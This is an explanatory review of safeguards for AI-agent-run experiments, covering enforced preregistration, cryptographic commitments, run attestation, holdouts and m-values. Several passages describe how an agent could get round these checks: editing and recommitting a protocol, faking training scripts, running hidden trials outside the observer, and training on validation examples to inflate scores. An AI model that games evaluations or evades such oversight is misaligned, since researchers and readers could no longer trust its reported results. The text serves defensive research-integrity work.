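Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, built the plan into the command that starts an experiment. The study examined whether AI-written software tests catch more bugs if a model writes further tests aimed at the bugs the first set missed. The command would not start a run unless the machine-readable protocol matched, byte for byte, the latest version committed (permanently saved) to the project's history. Otterson also fixed the criterion for support as a p-value below 0.05 and a difference in the predicted direction. Any other result counted as "not supported", which is simpler than a three-way verdict but does not separate evidence against a hypothesis from a lack of evidence.

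This check stops only unrecorded changes. A researcher, or an agent with the same access, can still edit the protocol, commit the new version and continue. The history will show the edit, but someone has to read the history to notice it. A stricter pipeline would compare the protocol with the version reviewers approved and deny the agent permission to replace that version.

Files other than the protocol also matter. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) lists the fingerprint of every script, and the analysis stops if any listed file has changed. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports that freezing the source code was not enough, because two versions of a system could differ only in how the compiled program behaved. The researchers therefore added a check at launch that blocks a mismatched system, although two of their experiments ran without it.

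*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system, in which AI agents did much of the work on a series of experiments testing whether a language model benefits from passing data through the same layers more than once. For each study, the researchers wrote or approved a specification that named the models to compare, the only differences allowed between them, the settings to hold constant, the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU-hours. In 11 of the 12 studies, they also registered predictions before the results were known.

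The agents could write code and run experiments within a specification, but four decisions belonged to the researchers, who could delegate them:

- approving new work, or any change to what a study compares
- merging changes into the shared code
- allowing runs that would exceed the budget
- concluding a study

Each run records its code, settings, data and software before it gets a processor, and nobody can alter the record later. A checker compares these records with the specification instead of relying on the agent's account. It flags undeclared differences, runs that match no planned model, and planned models without a run. The public record covers 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped.

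The LoopTitan checker only reports problems. The agents' rules tell them to stop a run that breaks the specification, so enforcement depends on the agents following those rules. Otterson's command is stricter about starting a run, while the LoopTitan checker examines more of what ran, so the two would work well together.

In one LoopTitan study, the team published its specification and four predictions at 10:28 on 3 November 2026 and had launched all eight runs by 13:42. The runs used 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU-hours, with no deviations from the plan. Of five predictions about one design choice, three held, one held in part and one failed. The first that held was that the change would reduce the model's error by more than 2 units. The reduction was 4.0 with the registered seed but averaged 1.4 over three seeds, which was within the range of chance. The team reported both figures, but one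 seed was too little evidence for the verdict to mean much.

A plan can also constrain the decision about what to report, which agents tend to skew towards a desired answer. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research in which a language model writes the plan, and software checks that it is complete and locks it before reading any outcome data. Fixed scripts run the analysis. Five pass-or-fail rules then determine whether the finding can be reported. They cover the number of tests tried, differences between scanners or sites, statistical power, sensitivity to the choice of analysis, and replication in a second dataset. Apart from the plan, the language model writes only the summary, and software discards any number in the summary that differs from the record.

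Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. It accepted at most 3% of them, while language-model judges and simpler rules accepted 23% to 38%. The judges accepted most findings that could have come from differences between scanning sites, even when they were given evidence of the problem. The comparison favours the system, because the team chose the kinds of flaws its rules check for. The system's strictest setting also withheld 59% of the claims that earlier research supported, mostly because they did not replicate in the second dataset.

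Enforcing a plan does not show that the measurements are sound. Otterson's first analysis found an enormous difference between models from two companies, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵, because a limit on output length had cut off the wordier model's answers without warning. The difference disappeared from that experiment after Otterson corrected the fault and reran the affected cases. Every run had passed the protocol check, and only a review of the finished analysis exposed the error. An outcome-neutral quality check of the kind used in registered reports, such as requiring that no answer reaches the length limit, would have caught it sooner.

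### When code crashes or an assumption fails

The plan should specify in advance which failures justify another attempt. A power cut has nothing to do with which method is better, so the software can repeat the run with the same seed. A breakdown in training is different, because the method itself may be unstable. Suppose A averages 80% accuracy, nine of B's runs average 82.1%, and B's tenth run collapses to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. If the researchers drop that run, B is 2.1 points ahead and the hypothesis is supported. If they keep it, B is 5 points behind on average, with an interval from about −21 to 11, and the verdict is inconclusive. Researchers could reasonably report the failure rate as a separate outcome instead, but they should choose the rule before they see which method collapsed.

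A plan also needs to limit the number of attempts. One of Otterson's cases failed repeatedly for technical reasons. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson logged a rule that another failure would count as missing data, and then applied it. From the start, the protocol for a second experiment allowed one rerun.

A plan's rules can also be too blunt. Panossian's plan required each of 320 samples to finish in a single attempt. Three steps had to run again because a local check of the study's timestamp files timed out, so the software labelled that stage of the experiment "INVALID". All 320 samples were complete, and every check on the data had passed. Panossian left the label in place, explained it and reported the planned verdict, which was that the results did not support the hypothesis. Readers might have trusted the explanation less if it had allowed a positive result to stand. A better plan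 would have separated checks on the data from checks on the software that ran the experiment.

The code can contain branches for problems that researchers can foresee. It might switch to a rank-based test if the scores are very skewed, or return "inconclusive" if too few runs finish. Vaccaro's template allows the design itself to branch after a pilot, for instance by giving agents harder questions if they get more than 90% right. A branch should not depend on which method is performing better. Even a branch that looks harmless can change the error rate, so researchers should run the plan, including its branches, on thousands of simulated datasets with no effect and count the false positives.

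Unforeseen problems call for an amendment to the plan. The log should keep the old version and record the new one, the reason, the date, the runs affected and which results anyone had already seen. Qian made three amendments, each before the runs it governed. The first dropped the temperature setting. The second corrected two inconsistencies, one of which would have made a prediction impossible to satisfy. The third came after the experiment's checks had caught faults in the original runs, but before those runs were repeated. Such an amendment deserves closer scrutiny because the faulty runs may already have revealed something about the results.

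If a plan is changed after anyone has seen the relevant results, the change belongs in a separate exploratory track and the original verdict stands. Wei and colleagues built a system that works this way. When a claim fails, the language model may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. Software rejects any revision that changes the question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the thresholds for passing, and the correction for multiple tests gets stricter with every hypothesis tried. A revision that passes counts only as exploratory until it also passes on data held out from the search. In one set of trials, 17% of the revised plans tested on held-out data passed.

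## Sealing a plan with cryptographic commitments

Even when software enforces a plan, readers need to know that it is the original plan and that it predates the results. Researchers can show both by publishing the plan in advance, but sometimes they can't publish it yet. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2024) kept the plan for their study of economists' reporting habits private because the economists in their sample could have looked it up. With a cryptographic commitment, researchers publish a short code now and the plan later, and anyone can then check that the plan has not changed.

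### Hashes and salts

The file fingerprints in an executable plan come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, always gives 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can hash a file quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash or to find two different files with the same hash.

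To commit to a plan, a researcher picks a long random number, called a salt, and publishes

c = H(plan, salt)

where H is the hash function. The researcher can't swap the plan later, because that would require a different plan and salt with the same hash. Cryptographers call this property binding. They call the other property hiding, which means that c reveals nothing about the plan until the researcher discloses the plan and the salt.

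Without the salt, the commitment would still be binding, but it might not hide much. Suppose a researcher predicts one of three verdicts for the comparison of training methods A and B, using one of 10 possible thresholds and one of 20 possible numbers of seeds. A rival who knows the format can hash all 600 combinations and see which one matches c. If the researcher adds a salt of 16 random bytes, the rival has to try each combination with 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible salts, which would take around ten trillion years per combination at a billion billion attempts per second.

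*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a protocol for testing forecasts of which research topics will grow, uses salts of this length. For two of the forecasts, the researchers committed to each ranked topic separately so they could reveal one without revealing the others. They also hashed the full list of candidate topics, which lets readers calculate how often a random forecast would have succeeded.

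### The procedure, step by step

The researchers comparing A and B could seal their plan as follows.

1. They freeze the plan, the scripts and a list of data-file hashes in one archive. If they use a language model whose parameters are public, they include the hash of the exact version, as Vaccaro recommends.
2. They generate a salt and calculate c.
3. They send c to an outside timestamping service and wait for confirmation.
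4. They run the experiment.
5. They publish the archive and the salt with the results.
6. A reader recalculates c, checks that it matches, and checks that the timestamp is earlier than the first result.

The archive has to stay unchanged, because even correcting a typo would change the hash. Panossian's paper on the finished experiment on turning psychological theories into code therefore reproduced the sealed plan unaltered, including three statements that had become out of date.

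Panossian used two kinds of timestamp, neither of which requires the service to see the plan. The first comes from a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time under the internet standard RFC 3161. The second comes from OpenTimestamps, a free service that combines many people's hashes and records the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is practically impossible to rewrite.

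A timestamp proves only that the file existed by the recorded time, so researchers should wait for the timestamp before starting the experiment. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the Bitcoin record for three steps of the study came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is the researchers' own logs. Bitcoin's rules also allow the time on a record to be wrong by an hour or more, so a signed timestamp is better for experiments that finish quickly.

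Registry dates can mislead too. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) lists a registration on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository. The registration shows the date 7 October 2026, but the project's log shows that it was not approved until 10 October, after the researchers had accessed the data.

### The economics trial registry

The American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials gives economists much of this protection without requiring any knowledge of cryptography. *Trial registration*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains that the registry dates each submission and every later change. Researchers can keep an uploaded plan hidden until the trial is complete. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs*, visitors can see all earlier versions of an entry, but they must download both versions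 of a changed document and compare them by hand.

The registry also lists hashes of uploaded files. A change record from the AEA RCT Registry (2025) shows that researchers updated one trial's entry at 8:54 am on 31 October 2025, 27 minutes after its last publication. The update includes a pre-analysis plan without tracked changes. The record gives two hashes for a file named "PAP uploaded.docx", so anyone with a copy can check whether it matches the file the researchers uploaded.

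Those hashes come from MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions for which cryptographers have constructed different files with the same hash. This matters little as long as the registry keeps the file itself, but a researcher who publishes only a hash should use SHA-256.

Economists have to trust the registry to preserve old versions and protect hidden ones. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust, but researchers can still choose never to reveal the plan. Some registries prevent this by setting a deadline for making plans public. According to the online guide *1 preregistration*, an embargoed plan stays private only until a set date, generally at most three years after submission.

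### Dates under the researcher's control

Many AI researchers rely on Git, which saves each version of a project with a date. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls such a date an "immutable mark", which is too strong, because Git takes the date from the user's own computer, and whoever controls the repository can reset the clock or rewrite the history.

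*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) examines whether AI agents that run the same model tend to fail at the same tasks. The researchers saved their hypotheses, sample sizes, main statistic and stopping rule in their own repository before the confirmatory runs, but did not post them to an outside registry. They acknowledge that the repository's timestamp is weaker than an external registration. The experiments took about four hours on a single day, so a plan written afterward and backdated by one day would have appeared to come first.

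The plan's contents are some evidence, though, that it was written before the results were known. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that agents running different models would fail together less often if the models came from different companies, and they reported that the results did not support this. Someone who invented the plan afterwards would probably have left that prediction out.

File dates are even weaker evidence of when a plan was written. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes for 16 planning documents, but their dates come from the researchers' own computer. The paper acknowledges that depositing the files now can't prove when they were written. *ContextEcho* (2026) likewise explains that its hashes show the plans are intact, but the evidence that they predate the data comes from dates written in the documents.

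Researchers can also destroy a file date by accident. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), the claim that one plan preceded its results by 4 hours and 52 minutes depended on the time the plan's file was last saved. The researchers later added the outcome to the same file, which overwrote that time, so nobody can check the claim.

| Source of the date | Who could falsify it |
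|---|---|
| The time a file was last saved | Anyone who can edit the file |
| A version saved in the researchers' own repository | Whoever controls the repository |
| A public registry | The registry |
| A signed timestamp | The timestamping authority |
| The Bitcoin blockchain | Practically nobody, but the date is only approximate |

When researchers have only weak evidence that a plan predates the results, they can make a more modest claim about it. In *The Recall Trap* (2026), the researchers saved one design on the same day that they first saw the main result. Only their run logs could show which came first, so they called the affected tests "design-committed" instead of preregistered. They also withdrew a reference to another preregistration after finding that no such document existed.

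Amendments need timestamps from a third party as much as the original plan does. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files with OSF at four milestones, from the initial plan to the final results, and kept amendments made between milestones in a private repository. Outsiders can confirm which version of the plan existed at each milestone, but they have to trust the private records for the exact order of amendments and runs in between.

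### Sealing many predictions and opening one

Even a perfect timestamp does not show how many other plans the researcher sealed. Suppose an agent seals 20 predictions of B's advantage over A, one for each half-point interval from −5 to 5 points. It runs the experiment, finds an advantage of 2.1 points, and reveals only the prediction of 2.0 to 2.5. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine, but the success means nothing because one of the 20 predictions was almost certain to be right. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) compares this kind of selective reporting to a woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the positive one.

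The remedy is to keep one numbered register for each project and require the researchers to open every entry at the end. Each entry should include the hash of the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder entries without breaking the chain. A reader who sees that the paper relies on entry 7 of 20 can then examine the other 19.

*Sealed bets* follows part of this procedure. When the researchers withdrew a forecast, they left its timestamp in place and declared the withdrawal in a later sealed file. But they do not publish those files, and OpenTimestamps does not record who submits a hash, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers also sealed other forecasts. A journal or registry should therefore run the register and issue the numbers itself. It also needs to know who is behind each project, or a researcher could register the same experiment 20 times under different names.

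### Running the experiment before sealing the plan

An agent could also train both methods, write a plan that predicts the outcome it has already seen, and then seal the plan. The hash and timestamp would still be valid. Someone other than the agent can prevent this by controlling the data or the computing power until the plan is sealed. Alternatively, the plan can depend on something that does not exist yet, such as the next language model to be released, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes.

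Random numbers determined which format each part of Panossian's experiment would use. A public source run by NIST, the US standards agency, generated them at a specified time after the plan was sealed. Panossian therefore could not have run that exact experiment beforehand, although a private trial with other random numbers was possible.

### Tying reported numbers to an actual run

Even if researchers seal only one plan and have no results when they seal it, they can still run something else, or run nothing and make up the numbers. Otterson required every reported number to be recomputable from logs of the individual runs. This helps expose copying mistakes, but it can't rule out fabrication because Otterson controlled the logs.

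In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (first published May 2026), Keita and Homan call for stronger evidence. They show readers two plausible but invented tables of results for a language-processing task and ask which is real. They argue that sharing code would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who runs the code can confirm that it produces results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper.

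They want conferences to require attestations, signed records of which computation ran and what it produced. Any system for making these records must have six properties:

- The program that observes the run does not alter it.
- The observer never reads the dataset, so researchers can keep sensitive data private.
- The record links the reported numbers to one particular run, with hardware activity that fits the claim.
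- Anyone can detect a later change to the record.
- An independent service, not the author, holds the key that signs the record.
- Anyone can verify the record without trusting the author.

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas to show that such a system is feasible. A researcher adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment. An observer program then captures what the script prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor and memory use every second. When the run ends, the program combines these records into one hash, which a remote service signs without access to the data or results.

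One public record covers a run that trained a small language model on short stories. It lasted 2 hours and 23 minutes, used up to 99% of the graphics processor's capacity, and ended with an error score of 1.1907 on the validation data. Another record covers a 1.8-second evaluation that used almost no measurable processor time, and the tool reported too little information to judge whether the activity was consistent with a real computation. The signature still ties the numbers to the script that printed them, but a script that printed invented numbers would look much the same, so someone would have to read the code to tell the difference.

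A reader can combine an attestation with a sealed plan. If the plan lists the hash of the training script, the reader can check that the attested run used that script and that the numbers in the paper match the run's output.

### Counting hidden attempts

An author could still make 20 attested runs and submit only the best. K-Veritas therefore registers every run with the signing service when the run ends, including runs that failed or that the author interrupted. Keita and Homan call this "run anchoring". The final record shows how many runs the author made and how many the author kept. The language-model record shows one run, which the author kept. If a record showed 20 runs with one kept, readers would know that the result might be the luckiest of 20 attempts.

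Software can use such counts to set a stricter significance threshold. Wei and colleagues' brain-imaging system corrects for the largest of three counts: tests declared in the plan, tests in the agent's log, and features the software analysed. If a plan declares one test but the log shows 20, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025.

However, one run can include many analyses. A script that tries 20 specifications and prints only the best counts as one run, so a checker has to read the code as well as the run count. If runs are registered only when they end, an author who dislikes the early scores might also be able to disconnect the computer before the run is counted. Registering each run at the start as well would be safer.

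K-Veritas has a stricter mode for recording AI agents. Before a session begins, the service signs a list of the kinds of action to record, such as writing files or using tools. The software then logs each action of these kinds before it takes effect, including the agent responsible and a hash linking the entry to the previous one. It does not log other kinds of action. Keita and Homan stress that instructing an agent to keep its own log is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause the agent to skip an entry.

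### What attestation misses

The simplest way to evade attestation is to run the experiment without the observer. An author could try 20 seeds on another computer, pick the best, and repeat only that run under K-Veritas. The record would correctly show one run made and one kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that run anchoring can't count runs made outside the observer. Sealing the choice of seed would not help either if the author had already made the hidden runs.

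An author who controls the computer's operating system can also feed the observer false readings. The signing service receives only a hash of the record, so it cannot detect that the record is false. Someone who stole the service's key could sign a record of any experiment, real or invented. Even without tampering with the operating system, an author could write a script that keeps the processor busy while printing chosen numbers.

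Keita and Homan reply that attestation at least makes fraud harder. An author now needs only a text editor to fabricate a result, but under their system would have to run real computation or tamper with the machine. This is a good argument for casual fraud but less persuasive for automated research, since an AI agent can write a fake training script quickly and with little effort. A pipeline's operator can block some of the agent's routes to fraud by denying it administrative control of the machine and access to other computers, but those routes remain open to the operator.

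The system is also still small, with 43 records in its public registry by October 2026. Keita and Homan want conferences to accept attestations voluntarily at first and to require them within about three to eight years. They take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over which results count as legitimate, so they propose having several independent services and letting reviewers accept papers without attestations or reject papers with them. But reviewers' discretion would be hard to preserve if conferences rejected papers without attestations before review, which is one of the options Keita and Homan propose for the final stage.

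## Keeping results unknown when experiments are cheap to rerun

Registering a plan proves little if the researcher has already run the experiment privately. Psychologists can seldom run a study in advance, because they would have to recruit several hundred people twice. A computational experiment may take only minutes, so a researcher can try many versions before registering one.

In *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), researchers tested how much such a search could improve a method's apparent performance. They invented a prediction method called AINET, which they had no reason to expect to work well, and registered a simulation study comparing it with four established methods. AINET consistently beat only one of them. The researchers then changed how they simulated the data, dropped a competitor that AINET still could not clearly beat, and reported only the conditions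 that favored AINET. These changes made AINET look like an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that requiring registration can't stop someone from making all these changes first and registering the protocol afterwards.

Rerunning the best setting with new seeds removes only some of the luck. If a researcher privately tries 20 settings for training method B and then compares the best one with method A on the same test images, a setting that happens to suit those images will do well again. The final run therefore has to use something the researcher could not have tested settings on beforehand, such as an unreleased model or data nobody on the team has seen.

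### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Researchers increasingly use language models to label or judge their data, and can p-hack by rewording the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a protocol with four steps:

1. The researchers develop their prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
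2. They preregister all of this, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule must be exact enough for an outsider to apply, or the researchers could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or withdraws an old one.

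They tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the correct share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

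The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some changed the randomness of the answers or presented ten items at once. Others nudged the model, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least 3 percentage points above the true value. For every hack, the team checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released:

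mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model / hacks that have a next model to test

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0% | 50% |
| Share that counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Valid combinations of model and configuration that produced a hack | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
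| 95% confidence interval for the mitigation rate | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Fourteen of the models were released before the team's preregistration on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after it was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven configurations had produced a hack on the last model before the preregistration, but six of them failed to produce one on Grok 4.20.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a more strategic researcher, who registers either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or above. It was at least 50% when they analysed each company's models separately, though some of those groups contained few hacks. Changing the threshold for a hack made little difference unless the threshold was very low.

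The team also checked that the protocol still detects real effects, since a protocol that never found anything would block every hack. They resampled the food diaries so that the later day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model had detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did when it measured again.

Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model.

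### What the remaining quarter implies

About a quarter of the hacks worked again on the next model. For the peer reviews, that is more than twice the 12% of configurations that produced hacks overall, so some hacks probably work because different models make the same mistakes. Four of the six that recurred used prompts presenting ten reviews at once, and they recurred across three consecutive releases. Waiting for a new model does not help if it makes the same mistake, just as recruiting new participants does not fix a loaded question about how old they feel.

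In the food-diary result, by contrast, most hacks were probably small random fluctuations. A hack recurred 27% of the time, hardly more often than the 24% overall rate. If a model's 100 judgements were coin tosses, at least 53 would favour the later day about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 184 results reached 59%, roughly what a significance test would require. The 72.7% may therefore mostly measure how often a fluctuation disappears, so it is weak evidence that the protocol stops deliberate steering.

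A determined researcher could also register several hacks separately. If each independently had a 27% chance of recurring, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of four did. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, but a researcher could spread them across several registries.

The protocol replaces the model but keeps the dataset. If the researcher had picked 100 reviews because they sounded machine-written, the next model would probably misclassify them too. The protocol also doesn't help compare two training methods, because no outside model produces the measurements.

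### Searching one sample and confirming on another

Researchers can instead let an agent search freely on one part of the data, then test its final choice once on a part it had no access to, called a holdout. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tried this with professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Shin asked agents to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters in a way that beat the simple average, which is surprisingly hard to do.

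The setup has four files. The instructions give the goal, the rules and the number of attempts. An evaluator holds the data and the scoring rule, passes only past data to the forecasting script and returns the script's average error. The forecasting script is the only file the agent may edit. A log records every attempt, including failures. Shin could detect a forbidden edit from the file history, but the setup did not block one.

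Three separate runs made 661 attempts using data up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the holdout, which covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the runs had finished. The table gives each method's error relative to the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run 1 (232 attempts) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
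| Agent run 2 (228 attempts) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent run 3 (201 attempts) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters, from an earlier study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Without the holdout, all three runs would have looked like discoveries. Run 2 appeared to halve the error, but on new data the reduction was 19%. Run 3 did worse than the simple average. The two gains that survived are uncertain because 36 quarters are too few to rule out luck (one-sided p-values of 0.18 and 0.13). Run 3's failure is also uncertain, because its relative error on the holdout was 0.962 when Shin rebuilt the dataset from revised growth figures.

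A holdout also can't show whether the agent answered the question it was given. Shin told the agents to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but they drifted towards other methods as easy gains ran out. Most of run 2's advantage came from correcting each forecast for the latest error, and without that step its holdout error was 0.990. The drift was visible in the log, but if the method matters, the plan should include code that enforces the restriction.

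The language model's training data may include information about the holdout. A model trained in 2025 was probably trained on text about the 2020 slump, even if the figures are nowhere in its working folder. Shin also warns that an agent with internet access could download the data, and recommends cutting off that access during the search.

### How repeated checks wear out a holdout

The holdout test has to come last. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes an automated search for ways to make AI agents use less text. The researchers freeze each candidate before testing it on a holdout benchmark, and reject it without further tuning if it fails. If a failed candidate could be revised and retested, the holdout would become part of the search.

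Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random numbers to show how reusing a holdout set can make a useless model look accurate. They generated 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label unrelated to any of them, and put 10,000 cases in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout. A simulated analyst kept only variables correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. The combination predicted the label with over 63% accuracy on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%.

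The analyst's checks reveal which variables happen to match the label in the holdout, even though testing every variable on separate data looks careful. Each coincidence is tiny, but 500 of them add up to 13 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting software between the analyst and the holdout. If a result is about the same in the training and holdout sets, the software returns only the training figure, which reveals very little about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the software stops answering. In the random-number experiment, this prevented the false 63%, although the settings were less strict than the mathematical guarantee requires.

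The budget limits how often the analyst can be wrong. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses such a system can tolerate grows only with the square of the holdout's size. It recommends exploring one sample with these methods, then confirming the findings on a separate holdout before publication.

AI agents may overfit a holdout more slowly than the random-number experiment suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models for eight machine learning tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw only their overall score on a validation set, and those scores stayed close to the scores on a hidden holdout throughout. When agents could see the individual validation examples and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, they often trained on those examples, and at 38 of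 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

A score can also reveal less than a number. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, they did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw exact scores. This restriction also makes it possible to calculate how far luck could have inflated the result. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts and improves on its best score seven times. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one model. In the worst case, the agent has therefore picked the luckiest of 14 million models. The margin of error is at most

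√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 examples and divided a 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements. The margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. Fourteen million possibilities only double it, because very large errors are so unlikely.

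This calculation assumes that the agent learned nothing about the validation data elsewhere, including during its training. The team also tested for overfitting by giving a fresh agent only the training data and a short description of the method, then having it try to match the result. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens (word fragments), the fresh agents fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64.

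### Data that someone else holds, or that nobody has collected

If another party holds the data, nobody has to trust the researcher's own safeguards. In the comparison of A and B, a laboratory with no stake in either method could photograph new test images, keep them private and run the sealed code on them once. PCI Registered Reports refuses studies whose authors already know the results of the planned analyses. For a computational experiment that is easy to rerun, though, it would usually have to rely on the authors' own statement that they don't know the results.

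Researchers can't keep a simulation's results unknown by locking away the data, because anyone can generate more. But they can divide the work. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* cites a project in which one group simulated the data and another analysed them. If the analysts do not choose the conditions, they can't pick ones that favour their own method. A single team can instead shuffle the names of the methods and restore them only after finalising the analysis. This is easier but a weaker safeguard, because researchers may recognise their own method from its results, and they may have tuned the conditions before shuffling.

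Using another party means someone has to find, pay and trust it. Using data that do not exist yet requires less trust, but researchers may have to wait a long time for enough of them. If Shin had registered the agents' methods at the end of 2016 and waited for data from the same 36 quarters, the test would have taken nine years.

### Measuring how unusual a known result is

Sometimes the data are public and the researchers have already analysed them, so nobody can restore their ignorance. A reader can still ask whether the reported result is typical of what other reasonable analyses would have found. Miao and colleagues, who ran the experiments on agents with opposing beliefs, designed the m-value to answer this. Whereas a p-value concerns one analysis repeated on new data, the m-value keeps the data fixed and measures how often a different defensible analysis would give a result at least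 as extreme:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 66 of 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03. Doubling the fraction allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

To get the set of analyses, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

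1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each description analyse the data, and the software logs every specification they try.
3. An AI reviewer removes specifications with major errors.
4. The software compares the reported result with all those that remain.

Sixty agent runs on whether immigration reduces support for welfare produced over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained. The whole set cost about $100, and readers can use it to judge any result on that question from the same data.

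Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have fallen in the most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, which are bound to be more extreme than others, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

The excess is consistent with selective reporting, but it could also arise if human researchers use methods that the agents rarely try. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that did not appear in the agents' set. An expert with an unusually good method could get a small m-value for an honest result. The 13.5% also comes from only 42 teams, several of which may have contributed many similar analyses.

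A large m-value also doesn't make a result robust. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. A result 3 standard errors below zero would therefore count as both significant and typical, even though 29% of the analyses did not give a negative estimate. Readers need to see the whole spread as well as the m-value. They also need to know which agents, beliefs and prompts produced the spread, although a second set of analyses from a different model agreed with the first on 93% of the human results that fell in the extreme 5%.

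### Choosing a safeguard

The best choice depends mainly on what the researcher could already have tried.

| Situation | Safeguard | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A language model labels or generates the data | Register for the next eligible model | A wait of about two weeks; models may share the same mistake |
| The researchers want to search for a good method and have plenty of data | Let an agent search one part, then test its choice once on a holdout | Less data for the search, and no second attempt |
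| The search needs many rounds of feedback | Reveal only whether each attempt improved, and keep a separate holdout for the end | The calculated margin of error grows with each improvement |
| An independent group can supply or guard new data | Send it the sealed code to run once | Time, money and trust in that group |
| The researchers have already analysed the only available data | Report the m-value and the full spread of results | It does not control the false-positive rate |

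New data from an independent group offer the strongest protection and are often worth the expense for an important claim. A holdout kept by the researchers costs less, but outsiders have to trust that the researchers used it only once. Registering for the next model takes so little effort that researchers should consider it for any study that relies on a language model's judgements, preferably with new data as well.

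The m-value is a last resort for judging a result after the fact. PCI Registered Reports suggests reporting many specifications as one precaution when authors have already seen key data. If a researcher has already compared A and B on the only suitable test images and nobody can supply more, the honest course is to say so and call the comparison exploratory.

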